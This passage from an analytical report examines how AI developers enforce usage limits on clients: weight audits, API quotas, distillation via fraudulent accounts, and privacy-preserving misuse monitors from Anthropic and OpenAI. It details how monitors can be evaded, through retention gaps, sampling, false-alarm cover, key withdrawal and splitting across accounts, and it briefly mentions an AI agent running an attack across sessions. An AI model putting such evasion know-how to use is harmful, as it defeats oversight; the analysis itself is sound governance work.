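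Copying the weights leaves every declared server in place and working, so an auditor who checked all 1,250 the next morning would find nothing wrong.

The auditor could search the client's disks for stray copies of the weights by comparing hashes, but this would miss any copy that someone had altered or encrypted. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that even the examined disks hold no stray copies.

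Deletion is hard to certify for the same reason. An auditor can watch the client fill a disk with random data and then read all of it back, which shows that the disk has no room left for the weights. To certify deletion, the auditor would have to do this for every disk that ever held a copy, including automatic backups, a cloud company's storage and an engineer's laptop. Even an honest client may not know where all the copies are.

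A careful deletion certificate lists the systems the client wiped, with the method and date for each, and includes the signer's statement that they know of no other copy. The auditor can check the list, but has to rely on the signer's honesty and knowledge for the statement about other copies.

### Making concealment harder

A client that means to cheat will still consider its chances of getting caught, and a developer can raise them. A dishonest client can use ten days' notice of an audit to prepare, but if visits are unannounced, it has to keep up the deception all year. The sampling formula applies to visits as well: if a client breaks a limit on one day in ten, 12 visits on random days have a 72 per cent chance of catching it at least once. These visits have almost no chance of catching someone copying model weights if the copy takes only 13 minutes.

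An unannounced visit also depends on the client letting the inspector in, and the two sides may disagree about whether the client has cooperated. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry accused Supermicro in November 2026 of giving only limited cooperation to a separate investigation, while the company said it had been responsive. A contract can reduce such disputes by stating how quickly the client must admit an inspector and which records it must hand over.

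Continuous logging covers the time between visits. If the network equipment sends a record of every large transfer straight to an outside party, the client cannot erase it later. The developer can also require a slow outbound connection. At 10 megabits per second, sending a terabyte takes more than nine days, which gives someone time to notice. However, these logs would not record a drive that someone carries out of the building.

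Limiting the weights to a few permitted locations makes it easier to stop people from carrying copies out, because guards can search everyone who leaves. It also simplifies the auditor's job, because running the model anywhere else is a breach, whatever the purpose.

The people who make or use a hidden copy of the weights know about it even when no inspector can find it, so whistleblowers may be the developer's best source of information. US trade-secret law protects an employee who confidentially reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a lawyer, but exceeding a compute limit in a private contract may not violate any law. The contract can require the client to let its staff speak to the auditor and forbid retaliation against those who do. These terms are less likely to help if only one or two people know about the copy.

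Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, which show how much work it takes to catch deliberate deception. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second, they spend months and rely on direct evidence, but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third, they monitor the company continuously for years and can detect most concealment.

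The fourth and highest level adds unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering, several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers who report theft or undeclared compute. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the lowest level achievable and the highest infeasible, though they thought the highest might become possible by late 2027 with enough investment. They expect the fourth level to reveal even fairly small hidden inference jobs. That seems optimistic for jobs run on a copy of the weights that has left the client's premises, because probably only an informant would reveal such a copy.

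### Cost, confidentiality and who pays

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of four levels and $1 million or more at the second. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These figures are for companies that develop leading models, and checking a client against a few contractual limits should cost less. But even a $100,000 audit makes little sense for a client that pays the developer $200,000 a year. A developer with many clients might audit the largest ones regularly and a random selection of the rest.

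Clients also worry about what an auditor will see. Logs can reveal a client's customers, security arrangements and uses of the model, and the developer may be a competitor. An independent auditor can examine this material and give the developer only the findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive records, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The developer then has to trust the auditor's judgement, because it cannot check the evidence itself.

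This makes the auditor's independence important. In a SOC 2 examination, the company under examination normally hires and pays the accountant, who then has a reason to report favorably. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and, from the third level up, to be paid by someone other than the company they audit.

If the developer pays for an audit, the auditor may favour the developer, and the developer could use repeated audits to pressure a client. But paying for an audit does not guarantee that the auditor will serve the payer's interests. In the Supermicro case, the allegedly "friendly" auditor was supposed to be checking a customer for the manufacturer.

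Software and royalty contracts often require the party that requests an audit to pay for it, unless the auditor finds an underpayment above an agreed percentage, in which case the audited party pays. The same rule could apply to a client that exceeds its compute limit by more than, say, 5 per cent. The auditor's fee should be the same in either case, so that the auditor gains nothing by finding a breach or missing one.

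## What can be enforced when the client never holds the weights?

When a client can use a model only by sending requests to someone else's servers, the operator of those servers can count the requests, refuse them or close the account. Nobody has to inspect the client's machines to learn how much inference it used. But the operator cannot easily find out who is behind an account or what happens to the answers after sending them.

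### Deciding who gets access

Opening an ordinary API account may take little more than an email address and a payment card, neither of which proves much about the customer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the May 2026 documentation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. All four link requests to an authenticated account, but Ansari distinguishes this from full "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. Anthropic also collects identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances.

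If the customer is a company, the developer may need to know who owns it. Anthropic already refused customers in China and some other countries, but a Chinese company could open an account through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries, wherever the organisation operates.

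Company registers can often confirm direct ownership, but indirect ownership is harder to trace, and there is more than one way to calculate it. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of the client. Multiplying the shares gives 36 per cent, which is under the threshold, but the Chinese company has a majority at each step and so controls the client. A test based only on shares would also miss an investor with 49 per cent and a private agreement to run the business. Ownership can change after the check, so a contract should require the client to report a sale.

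Some developers also require customers to describe what they want to do, and open certain models only to those they approve. This works best when the approval covers something the developer can recognise later, such as a named team or project. The developer still can't tell from the approval what that team intends to do with the answers.

An approved client's administrators give employees roles that determine which models they can use. To connect, the employees' software presents a credential, usually an API key, which is a long secret code sent with each request. According to Ansari, OpenAI lets large customers restrict connections to listed network addresses and require a digital certificate from the connecting machine. These measures make a stolen key less useful outside the approved environment, but they do little against someone already working inside it.

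Bloomberg reported an incident of that kind in April 2026. A small group of outsiders had allegedly used a contractor's environment to gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Its statement does not confirm that the outsiders got in. If they did, Anthropic's limit on who could use the model depended on how well the contractor controlled its own logins.

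Regional limits can apply to the location of the user or of the machines that run the model. A user's network address gives a rough location, but a rented server in a permitted country can disguise it. For machine location, Anthropic offers a setting that either keeps inference in the United States or allows it anywhere. Ansari points out that providers' records show which region accepted and routed a request, but do not measure the location of the chip that processed it. A developer that runs its own machines knows where they are, but one that relies on a cloud company has to trust what that company reports.

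### How a token quota limits compute

Hosted services measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A standard estimate is that each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter, meaning every weight that the model uses for that token. For a model with *N* active parameters that processes *T* tokens:

compute ≈ 2 × *N* × *T* FLOP

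Ansari records that Anthropic's lowest standard tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest up to 10 million. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, processing each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A client that used the full lower quota for 30 days would send about 1.3 billion tokens, requiring about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The higher quota would allow 432 billion tokens and about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the model's answers would take additional compute in both cases.

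The estimate is rough. Very long inputs take more compute than the formula gives, because the model also relates each token to earlier ones. Repeated inputs take less if the provider has stored the results of processing them earlier. The developer knows these details and the number of active parameters, so it can convert a FLOP limit into a token quota. The client usually can't check the conversion.

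The quota also has to count reasoning tokens, the text that some models generate before they answer. These can make up much of the computation, and all four services in Ansari's comparison account for them separately. OpenAI shows its customers only a summary of this reasoning, so a client that suspects overcharging cannot count the tokens itself.

A cap on the number of requests is a much looser limit on compute, because a request can contain anything from a sentence to a whole book. Spending caps are better, but how much compute they allow depends on the price. If a developer sells overnight processing at half price, a client willing to wait can use twice as much compute on the same budget. Some services also set separate quotas for different products, as Anthropic does for large batches of requests and for its hosted agents, so a limit on total compute has to add these together.

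Token quotas can limit what a client achieves with a model as well as how much the client uses it. Ansari notes that models can become more capable by reasoning for longer or attempting the same problem repeatedly, both of which use more tokens. A client with a small quota may therefore be unable to get the model's best results on hard problems.

### Several accounts and resale

A quota applies to a single account, but a client can open several. In the example above, 386 accounts on the lowest tier could together use 10²³ FLOP a month, slightly more than one account on the highest tier could use. The provider's meter would be accurate for each account but would not show that one client had used the total.

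In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude's abilities into their own models in this way. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. Even the lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute, so an average account could have made all its requests in under 14 minutes.

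The figures are Anthropic's own, and some accounts were probably much busier than others. But a quota on each account would have had to be extremely tight to stop the campaign, and it would have blocked ordinary customers first. Anthropic also described resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. The resellers mixed the suspicious requests with other customers' traffic and replaced accounts that Anthropic closed.

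Developers can respond by looking for accounts controlled by the same client. Anthropic said that shared payment methods and coordinated timing had helped it connect some of them. Once a developer has linked the accounts, it can apply one quota to all of them or close them. Stricter identity checks also help by making each new account more expensive to open. A client can still pay real people or companies to open accounts in their own names, and these will pass the checks.

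An authorised reseller, such as a company that builds a product on a hosted model, may send requests from thousands of its own customers through one account. The developer's quota then limits the product as a whole, and suspending the account for one user's misuse cuts off all the others too. A contract can require the reseller to label each request with a code that identifies the user without naming them. The developer can then set a limit for each user, although it has to trust the reseller not to give one user several codes.

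### When a cloud company runs the model

For every Claude model released before June 2026, prompts and answers on Amazon Bedrock stayed with AWS, which operates the service, and Anthropic never saw them, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports. Anthropic therefore depended on AWS to notice that a particular customer was misusing a model.

A developer's right to have a customer suspended is more useful if the contract sets a deadline for the suspension. The developer also needs some evidence that the suspension happened. It can open its own account and check that a withdrawn model no longer responds, but this shows only that its own account is blocked. To check whether other customers are blocked, it would need the cloud company's logs or an auditor who can read them.

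Quotas are also harder to enforce when several companies sell the same model. A client could buy Claude from Anthropic, AWS and Google and stay within its quota with each. To limit the client's total use, the three companies would have to share usage figures and recognise that the accounts belong to the same customer.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began requiring Bedrock customers who wanted either model to let AWS pass their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. Anthropic keeps these for 30 days to look for misuse. AWS still ran the machines, so Anthropic could now see this traffic but needed AWS to stop it.

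Anthropic had to rely on AWS in this way on 12 June, three days after the launch. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the two models. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. AWS announced the same day that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access because of the directive, while other Claude models stayed available.

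The government had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes Anthropic's decision to disable the models to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality. An account often belongs to a company with staff of many nationalities, and a network address shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship. On Bedrock, Anthropic would have needed AWS to collect citizenship information from its customers, who would have had to collect it from their own users.

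To obey the directive at once, Anthropic therefore had to block many people the directive did not cover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. The suspension was temporary, and by December AWS was again offering a Claude Fable model.

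### Ending a client's access

Suspending a hosted client stops further use, but the client keeps the answers it has already received and could still use them to train another model. Suspension is also expensive for the developer if the client is a large customer or brings in many users.

OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, an AI coding tool, illustrates these considerations. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it planned to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It cited a breach of contract by Twitter after Musk bought that company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

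OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of a breach. Their contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after control of Cursor changed. A change-of-control clause like this is much easier to apply than a ban on distillation, because the sale of a company is usually public and the developer does not have to prove misuse. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed. During the notice period, it kept its existing models available but refused to supply new ones.

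OpenAI's planned cut-off of Cursor would have had limited effect. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's models at about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor also had alternatives, including its own Composer 2. That model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

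Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys, or through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock. Each programmer with their own key would have had a separate account and quota, which OpenAI could suspend individually. But their requests and the models' answers would presumably still have passed through software that SpaceX controlled. If OpenAI was worried that SpaceX would train its own models on those answers, ending the contract would have removed only part of the risk.

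On 12 November, OpenAI extended access instead of ending it and set no new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

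OpenAI says the agreement contains stronger protections for its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies made the agreement possible. Neither company has described these protections, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI gained a way to detect distillation or only a firmer promise. Threatening to cut off access may have helped OpenAI get better terms, but OpenAI may also have needed the business. Clubic relays TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the financial terms have not been disclosed.

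### How ready these controls are, and against whom

Most of the controls described so far are already on sale. Ansari's paper, a preprint dated 10 September 2026, rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Each gets one of four ratings:

- Currently deployable: at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
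- Near-term: the technology exists but needs about two to three years of integration or scaling up.
- Requires R&D: important parts are missing, and filling the gaps would take roughly five to ten years.
- Speculative: the mechanism is only an academic idea.

Fifteen of the twenty are rated currently deployable, including all seven for enforcement. A technology gets this rating, the highest, if it is in commercial use, whether or not a regulator could rely on it. For example, Ansari counts reports of safety and capability tests as deployable because providers sell tools that produce them, but none of those providers signs the results, which would let others detect changes. The evidence also comes largely from the providers' own documentation, so it shows what they claim to offer, not how well it works.

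Ansari, the paper's only author, assigned all the ratings. A second person independently rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed on five. On the other two, signing a model's calls to outside software and inspecting its written reasoning, the second rater was one step more cautious. Both are among the fifteen, so the second rater's scores would reduce the total to 13. The paper reports agreement between the raters of 0.74 (Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This falls to 0.53 if large and small disagreements count equally. Seven mechanisms are too few to make either figure reliable.

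Ansari also considers who might try to defeat each mechanism. There are four possible roles (developer, deployer, end user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it) and three levels of capability, which gives twelve cases per mechanism. For each enforcement mechanism, the table shows how many of the twelve cases fall under each verdict.

| Enforcement mechanism | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
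|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and access control | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Filtering the model's outputs | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Limiting where inference runs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Rate limits | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Rules for what AI agents may do | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Authorising and isolating tools | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Switching off a deployment | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Across all seven, the mechanisms are rated adequate in only 15 of the 57 applicable cases. Rate limits are never rated inadequate. That seems generous if Anthropic's report of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts is right, because rate limits would have done little against that campaign unless Anthropic had first linked the accounts.

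None of the twenty mechanisms is rated adequate against a highly capable deployer with the resources of a state. Ansari's examples of hostile behavior include lying about which model is running and subverting attestation, which a deployer can do when it operates the machines itself. A state that only rents access has fewer options, because the developer still holds the weights and measures usage. But the state could set up companies in permitted countries, with genuine documents and local owners, and divide its requests among them. The developer could close any account it identified, but might never learn that the others were acting for the same state.

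## How far can use be monitored without reading the client's data?

A developer needs some record of two suspicious requests to connect them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an honest engineer, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

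Stolen API keys are hard to spot because a thief who uses a bank's key sends requests that look ordinary one at a time (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, 2026). Some attacks also run across many sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic described in September, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

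Many business clients, however, had bought access under zero data retention (ZDR), in which the developer agrees not to keep a client's prompts and outputs after processing a request. Automated filters can still examine each request as it arrives, but they cannot compare it with earlier ones. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

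Some clients cannot easily give up zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many of them work under tight rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. These clients also have to tell their own customers and change their contracts if another company stores such data.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

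Anthropic prioritized detection when it introduced a 30-day retention rule in June for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the only retention setting available for these models on Amazon Bedrock, and InfoQ reports that this setting allowed Anthropic's staff to review the data.

The rule upset clients who had chosen Bedrock because model developers never saw their data there. A hospital might have a contract with AWS covering health records but none with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, also warned European companies that US legal requests could reach data held by Anthropic. Clients had no warning, because the setting went live with the models. AWS let companies block it across all their accounts, but explained how only in a subsection of the documentation.

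Anthropic had expected objections to its retention rule. In a risk report in August, it called retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests, but conceded that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It argued that it had to store data "for a meaningful period of time" but, as Help Net Security notes, did not claim that detection required exactly 30 days.

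### A request under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which compares related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It also promised a technical white paper for September, but press reports on its privacy products in late November don't mention one. OpenAI's implementation guide describes some of the mechanics, and the consultancy Convective summarises the guide in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

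Suppose a bank employee asks an OpenAI model about a weakness in a piece of software.

1. The model answers, and an automated classifier checks the exchange by itself, as it would under ordinary ZDR.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
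3. If the bank manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.
4. Software examines related exchanges together. If it detects a risk, the bank receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. The bank investigates using its own records. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account, and the bank can appeal by sharing the relevant content.

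OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the content on its own machines under the client's keys. This could work like its existing scheme for customer keys, in which OpenAI generates a key for the data and the client's key service encrypts that key with a master key the client controls. To read the data later, OpenAI needs the client's service to decrypt the data key, and the client can refuse.

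OpenAI's promise of privacy limits what its staff can see, but its software still has to process readable text to find anything in it. The one exception for staff is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review them and make the reports US law requires.

The sampling rule could let short attacks through. Suppose it selects one exchange in ten, and an attacker makes five requests, none of which alarms the classifier. If the software can compare only stored records, it needs at least two of the five to detect the attack, and the chance of having them is about 8 per cent. With 50 such requests, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. Convective does not give the real sampling rate, which OpenAI has good reason to keep from attackers.

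OpenAI began offering the system to API customers on 22 September, in phases.

### The same request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible clients use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR), without the monitoring it had called essential weeks earlier.

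*Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, by Abdullahi, reports that a public beta opened on 23 November. If the bank employee now sends the same question to Claude through Bedrock, AWS transfers the prompt and answer to the bank's cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The bank encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who can open them and logs each access. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, by Metz, reports that clients must still keep the records for 30 days. "Zero retention" therefore refers only to what Anthropic and AWS keep.

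Anthropic wrote the monitoring software, but AWS runs it on Bedrock, and the data never leaves AWS's environment. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the software makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored records. It looks for serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and signs that someone has stolen the client's credentials.

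If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. This lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team looks up the transcripts in its own storage, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert with some metadata, but cannot open the transcripts.

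Anthropic does not say how far back the software looks. With records kept for only 30 days, an attacker who waits five weeks between steps could probably avoid having them compared. The beta did not yet cover Microsoft's Foundry service, although Microsoft was among the three cloud companies in the September announcement.

### When the client is the one breaking the rules

Both systems work well against an outsider or a rogue employee, because the client wants to stop them too. The client also knows things the developer does not, such as whether it ordered a simulated attack on its own network.

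If the client itself is misusing the model, it still receives the detailed alert and can close the case as a false alarm. Anthropic has no transcripts to check that decision against. In August, Gogia described OpenAI's design as one in which the client holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. He contrasted it with Anthropic's approach at the time, which was to seek enough content to investigate for itself. Anthropic has since adopted much the same division as OpenAI.

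The developer still has some power over a dishonest client. After several severe alerts, OpenAI could suspend the account and restore it only if the client shared the relevant exchanges. But the client would choose what to share and might alter it. The developer could detect alterations by keeping a hash of every record as the system writes it. Even then, the alerts alone would be weak evidence in a contract dispute, since they consist of a category and a severity rating from the developer's own software.

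A client that holds the keys may also be able to stop the monitoring. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a client can remove Anthropic's access to data that Anthropic stores. If the keys for client-held records work the same way, a client could block the scans by withdrawing access. Anthropic would presumably notice and could suspend the client, but it would not learn what the client was hiding.

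The monitors also do not cover most contractual limits. The developers' announcements discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons, stolen credentials and agents that exceed their instructions, but not distillation, resale or use outside an agreed purpose. A company that used a model's answers to train a competing model might never trigger an alert.

Attackers could also divide the work among several clients' accounts. If the software examines each client's storage separately, each set of records would contain only a few harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic argued that detection depends on comparing activity across accounts, but its public description of the new system does not specify whether the software can compare records from different clients.

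### Why developers and clients accept this

Developers have a commercial reason to accept weaker evidence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public when it changed its data retention policy. OpenAI was offering the same clients zero data retention (ZDR).

There is also a reasonable security argument for treating enterprise customers differently. A large bank is easy to identify, has its own regulators and would lose a great deal if Anthropic caught it attacking someone. Misuse is more likely to come from someone who has stolen the bank's API key, and the bank is well placed to deal with that. Anthropic has kept the June rule for non-enterprise subscribers, about whom it presumably knows less.

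Holding less data also protects the developer from demands for it. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes that OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit. Governments may want access as well. After the June launch, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned clients that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become closely related.

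For clients, the main attraction is that their own staff review the alerts. A Wells Fargo representative welcomed the arrangement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Large companies also routinely watch for misuse by insiders and now need to watch their AI agents too, and the system helps them do this. Anthropic does not charge for the system, although clients pay their cloud company for storage. More than 100 customers helped to design it, but these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their approval is weak evidence that the system would suit smaller companies that would have to find people to review the alerts.

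### False alarms

Reviewing alerts could take a lot of work, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose one request in a million is a flagrant breach, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. A million requests then produce about 1,000 false flags and, if the monitor never misses, one true one. More generally, if *p* is the share of requests that are breaches, *f* the false-positive rate and *d* the share of breaches the monitor detects:

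false flags per true flag = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*)

A monitor that catches half the breaches would therefore produce about 2,000 false flags for each true one. Even a monitor that caught every breach would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million to bring that ratio down to one to one.

A client that sends 2 million requests a day would have about 2,000 false flags to review. At ten minutes each, that is 333 hours of work, or a full day's work for about 42 people. Actual false-positive rates could be higher or lower, and the developers' announcements do not give any. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false positives, beyond saying that clients could investigate and appeal.

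Assessing many requests together can reduce false flags, because the monitor makes fewer judgements. If the million requests come from 10,000 users and one of them is an attacker, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of users produces about ten false flags for the one true one. But that error rate may be harder to achieve for users than for single requests, because someone who sends hundreds of requests has more chances to look suspicious.

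A second automated check can also reduce the number of false flags. If it clears 99 per cent of those raised by the first check, about ten remain for each true flag. It will clear far fewer if both checks make the same mistakes, for example by treating all legitimate security research as an attack.

False alarms make it easier for a dishonest client to hide. A client that dismisses all 1,001 flags as mistakes is wrong about only one of them, and a developer that sees only categories and severities cannot tell which. The developer could look for clients with unusually many flags, but this would reveal only large-scale misuse. In this example, 10 million requests produce about 10,000 false flags, and chance typically moves that total by about 100 in either direction. Ten real breaches would be undetectable within that variation, while 1,000 would be noticeable. Even then, the client might be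 a security company whose ordinary work triggers more alarms.

### Running the monitor inside protected hardware

Both the client and the developer also have to trust software that someone else runs. The bank has to trust that the monitor sends out only a category and some metadata, and Anthropic has to trust that AWS runs the monitor unaltered. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues for a technical check on both points, in which every request passes through access controls, safety filters and audit logging inside a trusted execution environment.

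Before anyone sends a prompt, the developer gives the monitor's code to the client, or to an auditor whom both trust, and they agree on the hash of the approved version. When the machine starts, the client's software compares the chip's attestation with the agreed hash and, if they match, opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. The developer can check the same attestation, so both know which monitor is running without relying on the operator's word.

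Attestation identifies the software but does not show whether it is well designed, so a bad monitor can still produce a valid attestation. The hardware also does not stop approved software from sending data elsewhere. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI agent inside a protected environment on AWS. If the agent uses the Claude API, its prompts still go to Anthropic, outside that environment.

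Someone has to read the monitor's code, and the parties may disagree about who. Clients want to know exactly what the monitor reports, while the developer has reason to hide the detection rules, because an attacker who knew them could practise avoiding them. An independent auditor could examine the rules in private and publish only a hash of the approved version. The client would have to trust the auditor and arrange a new review whenever the developer changed the rules.

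If the hardware is secure, an attested monitor would prevent a client from secretly replacing the software or changing its reports. It would not by itself give the developer more evidence about what the client was doing, but the two sides could agree in advance on when the software must reveal more. For instance, after three severe alerts it might encrypt the flagged exchanges so that only an independent reviewer could open them. The client could inspect that rule before signing the contract, but could not secretly switch it off later. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a feature.

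Parts of the technology are already in use. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists services run by Apple, Google and Meta in which the company hosting the model should be unable to read users' prompts. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced tests of a similar service called Private Inference, which should hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) describes the test as a closed alpha for a small group of companies, with no date for a wider launch.

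OpenAI plans to offer Private Inference alongside Private Safety Processing. In the OpenAI talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that remote attestation can support safety checks. But IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed Private Inference's technical design by late November. It is therefore unclear whether clients will be able to check which monitor examined their requests.

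Cryptography can also prove that a particular model produced an answer, but Gloria Z notes that it slows inference by several orders of magnitude. Protected hardware is much faster, but its users have to trust the chip maker. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with the approach, because outsiders have no good way to audit the chips.

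## Can weights run on a client's premises without the client being able to copy them?

Some clients want to run a model on their own premises so that no outside company handles their data. According to NVIDIA, clients that use a model heavily can also avoid paying for each request and predict their costs better. A developer can let clients run the model themselves by sending them encrypted weights. The client's machine runs the model, but the client never holds the decryption key in readable form.

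The hardware still has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, explains that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large models. Sealed weights therefore depend on a trusted execution environment.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a hospital wants to run a developer's model on its own server. The first eight steps below combine NVIDIA's design with the one by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The last step is optional, for a developer that wants access to expire.

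1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the hospital the encrypted file. The hospital can keep it on an ordinary disk and copy it freely, because the file is useless without the key.
2. The hospital starts a software image, a single package containing an operating system and the program that runs the model. As the server loads each part, the hardware records a hash of it, which engineers call a measurement.
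3. The image creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in protected memory.
4. The image asks the developer's key server for a challenge, a random number that the server will accept only once.
5. The server's main processor (CPU) and its AI chip (GPU) sign attestations. Together these identify the chips and tie the measurements to the challenge and the public key.
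6. The key server checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the chips' certificates, and that the challenge is the one it has just sent. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
7. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the image's public key and sends it. The message crosses the hospital's network, but only the image can open it.
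8. The image decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. The model can now answer questions.
9. When the permitted period ends, the image must obtain a new key release or erase the weights and stop.

The challenge prevents replay, in which the hospital records a valid attestation from an approved machine and sends it later on behalf of another machine. Including the public key in the attestation stops the hospital from pairing a genuine attestation with its own public key to obtain the decryption key.

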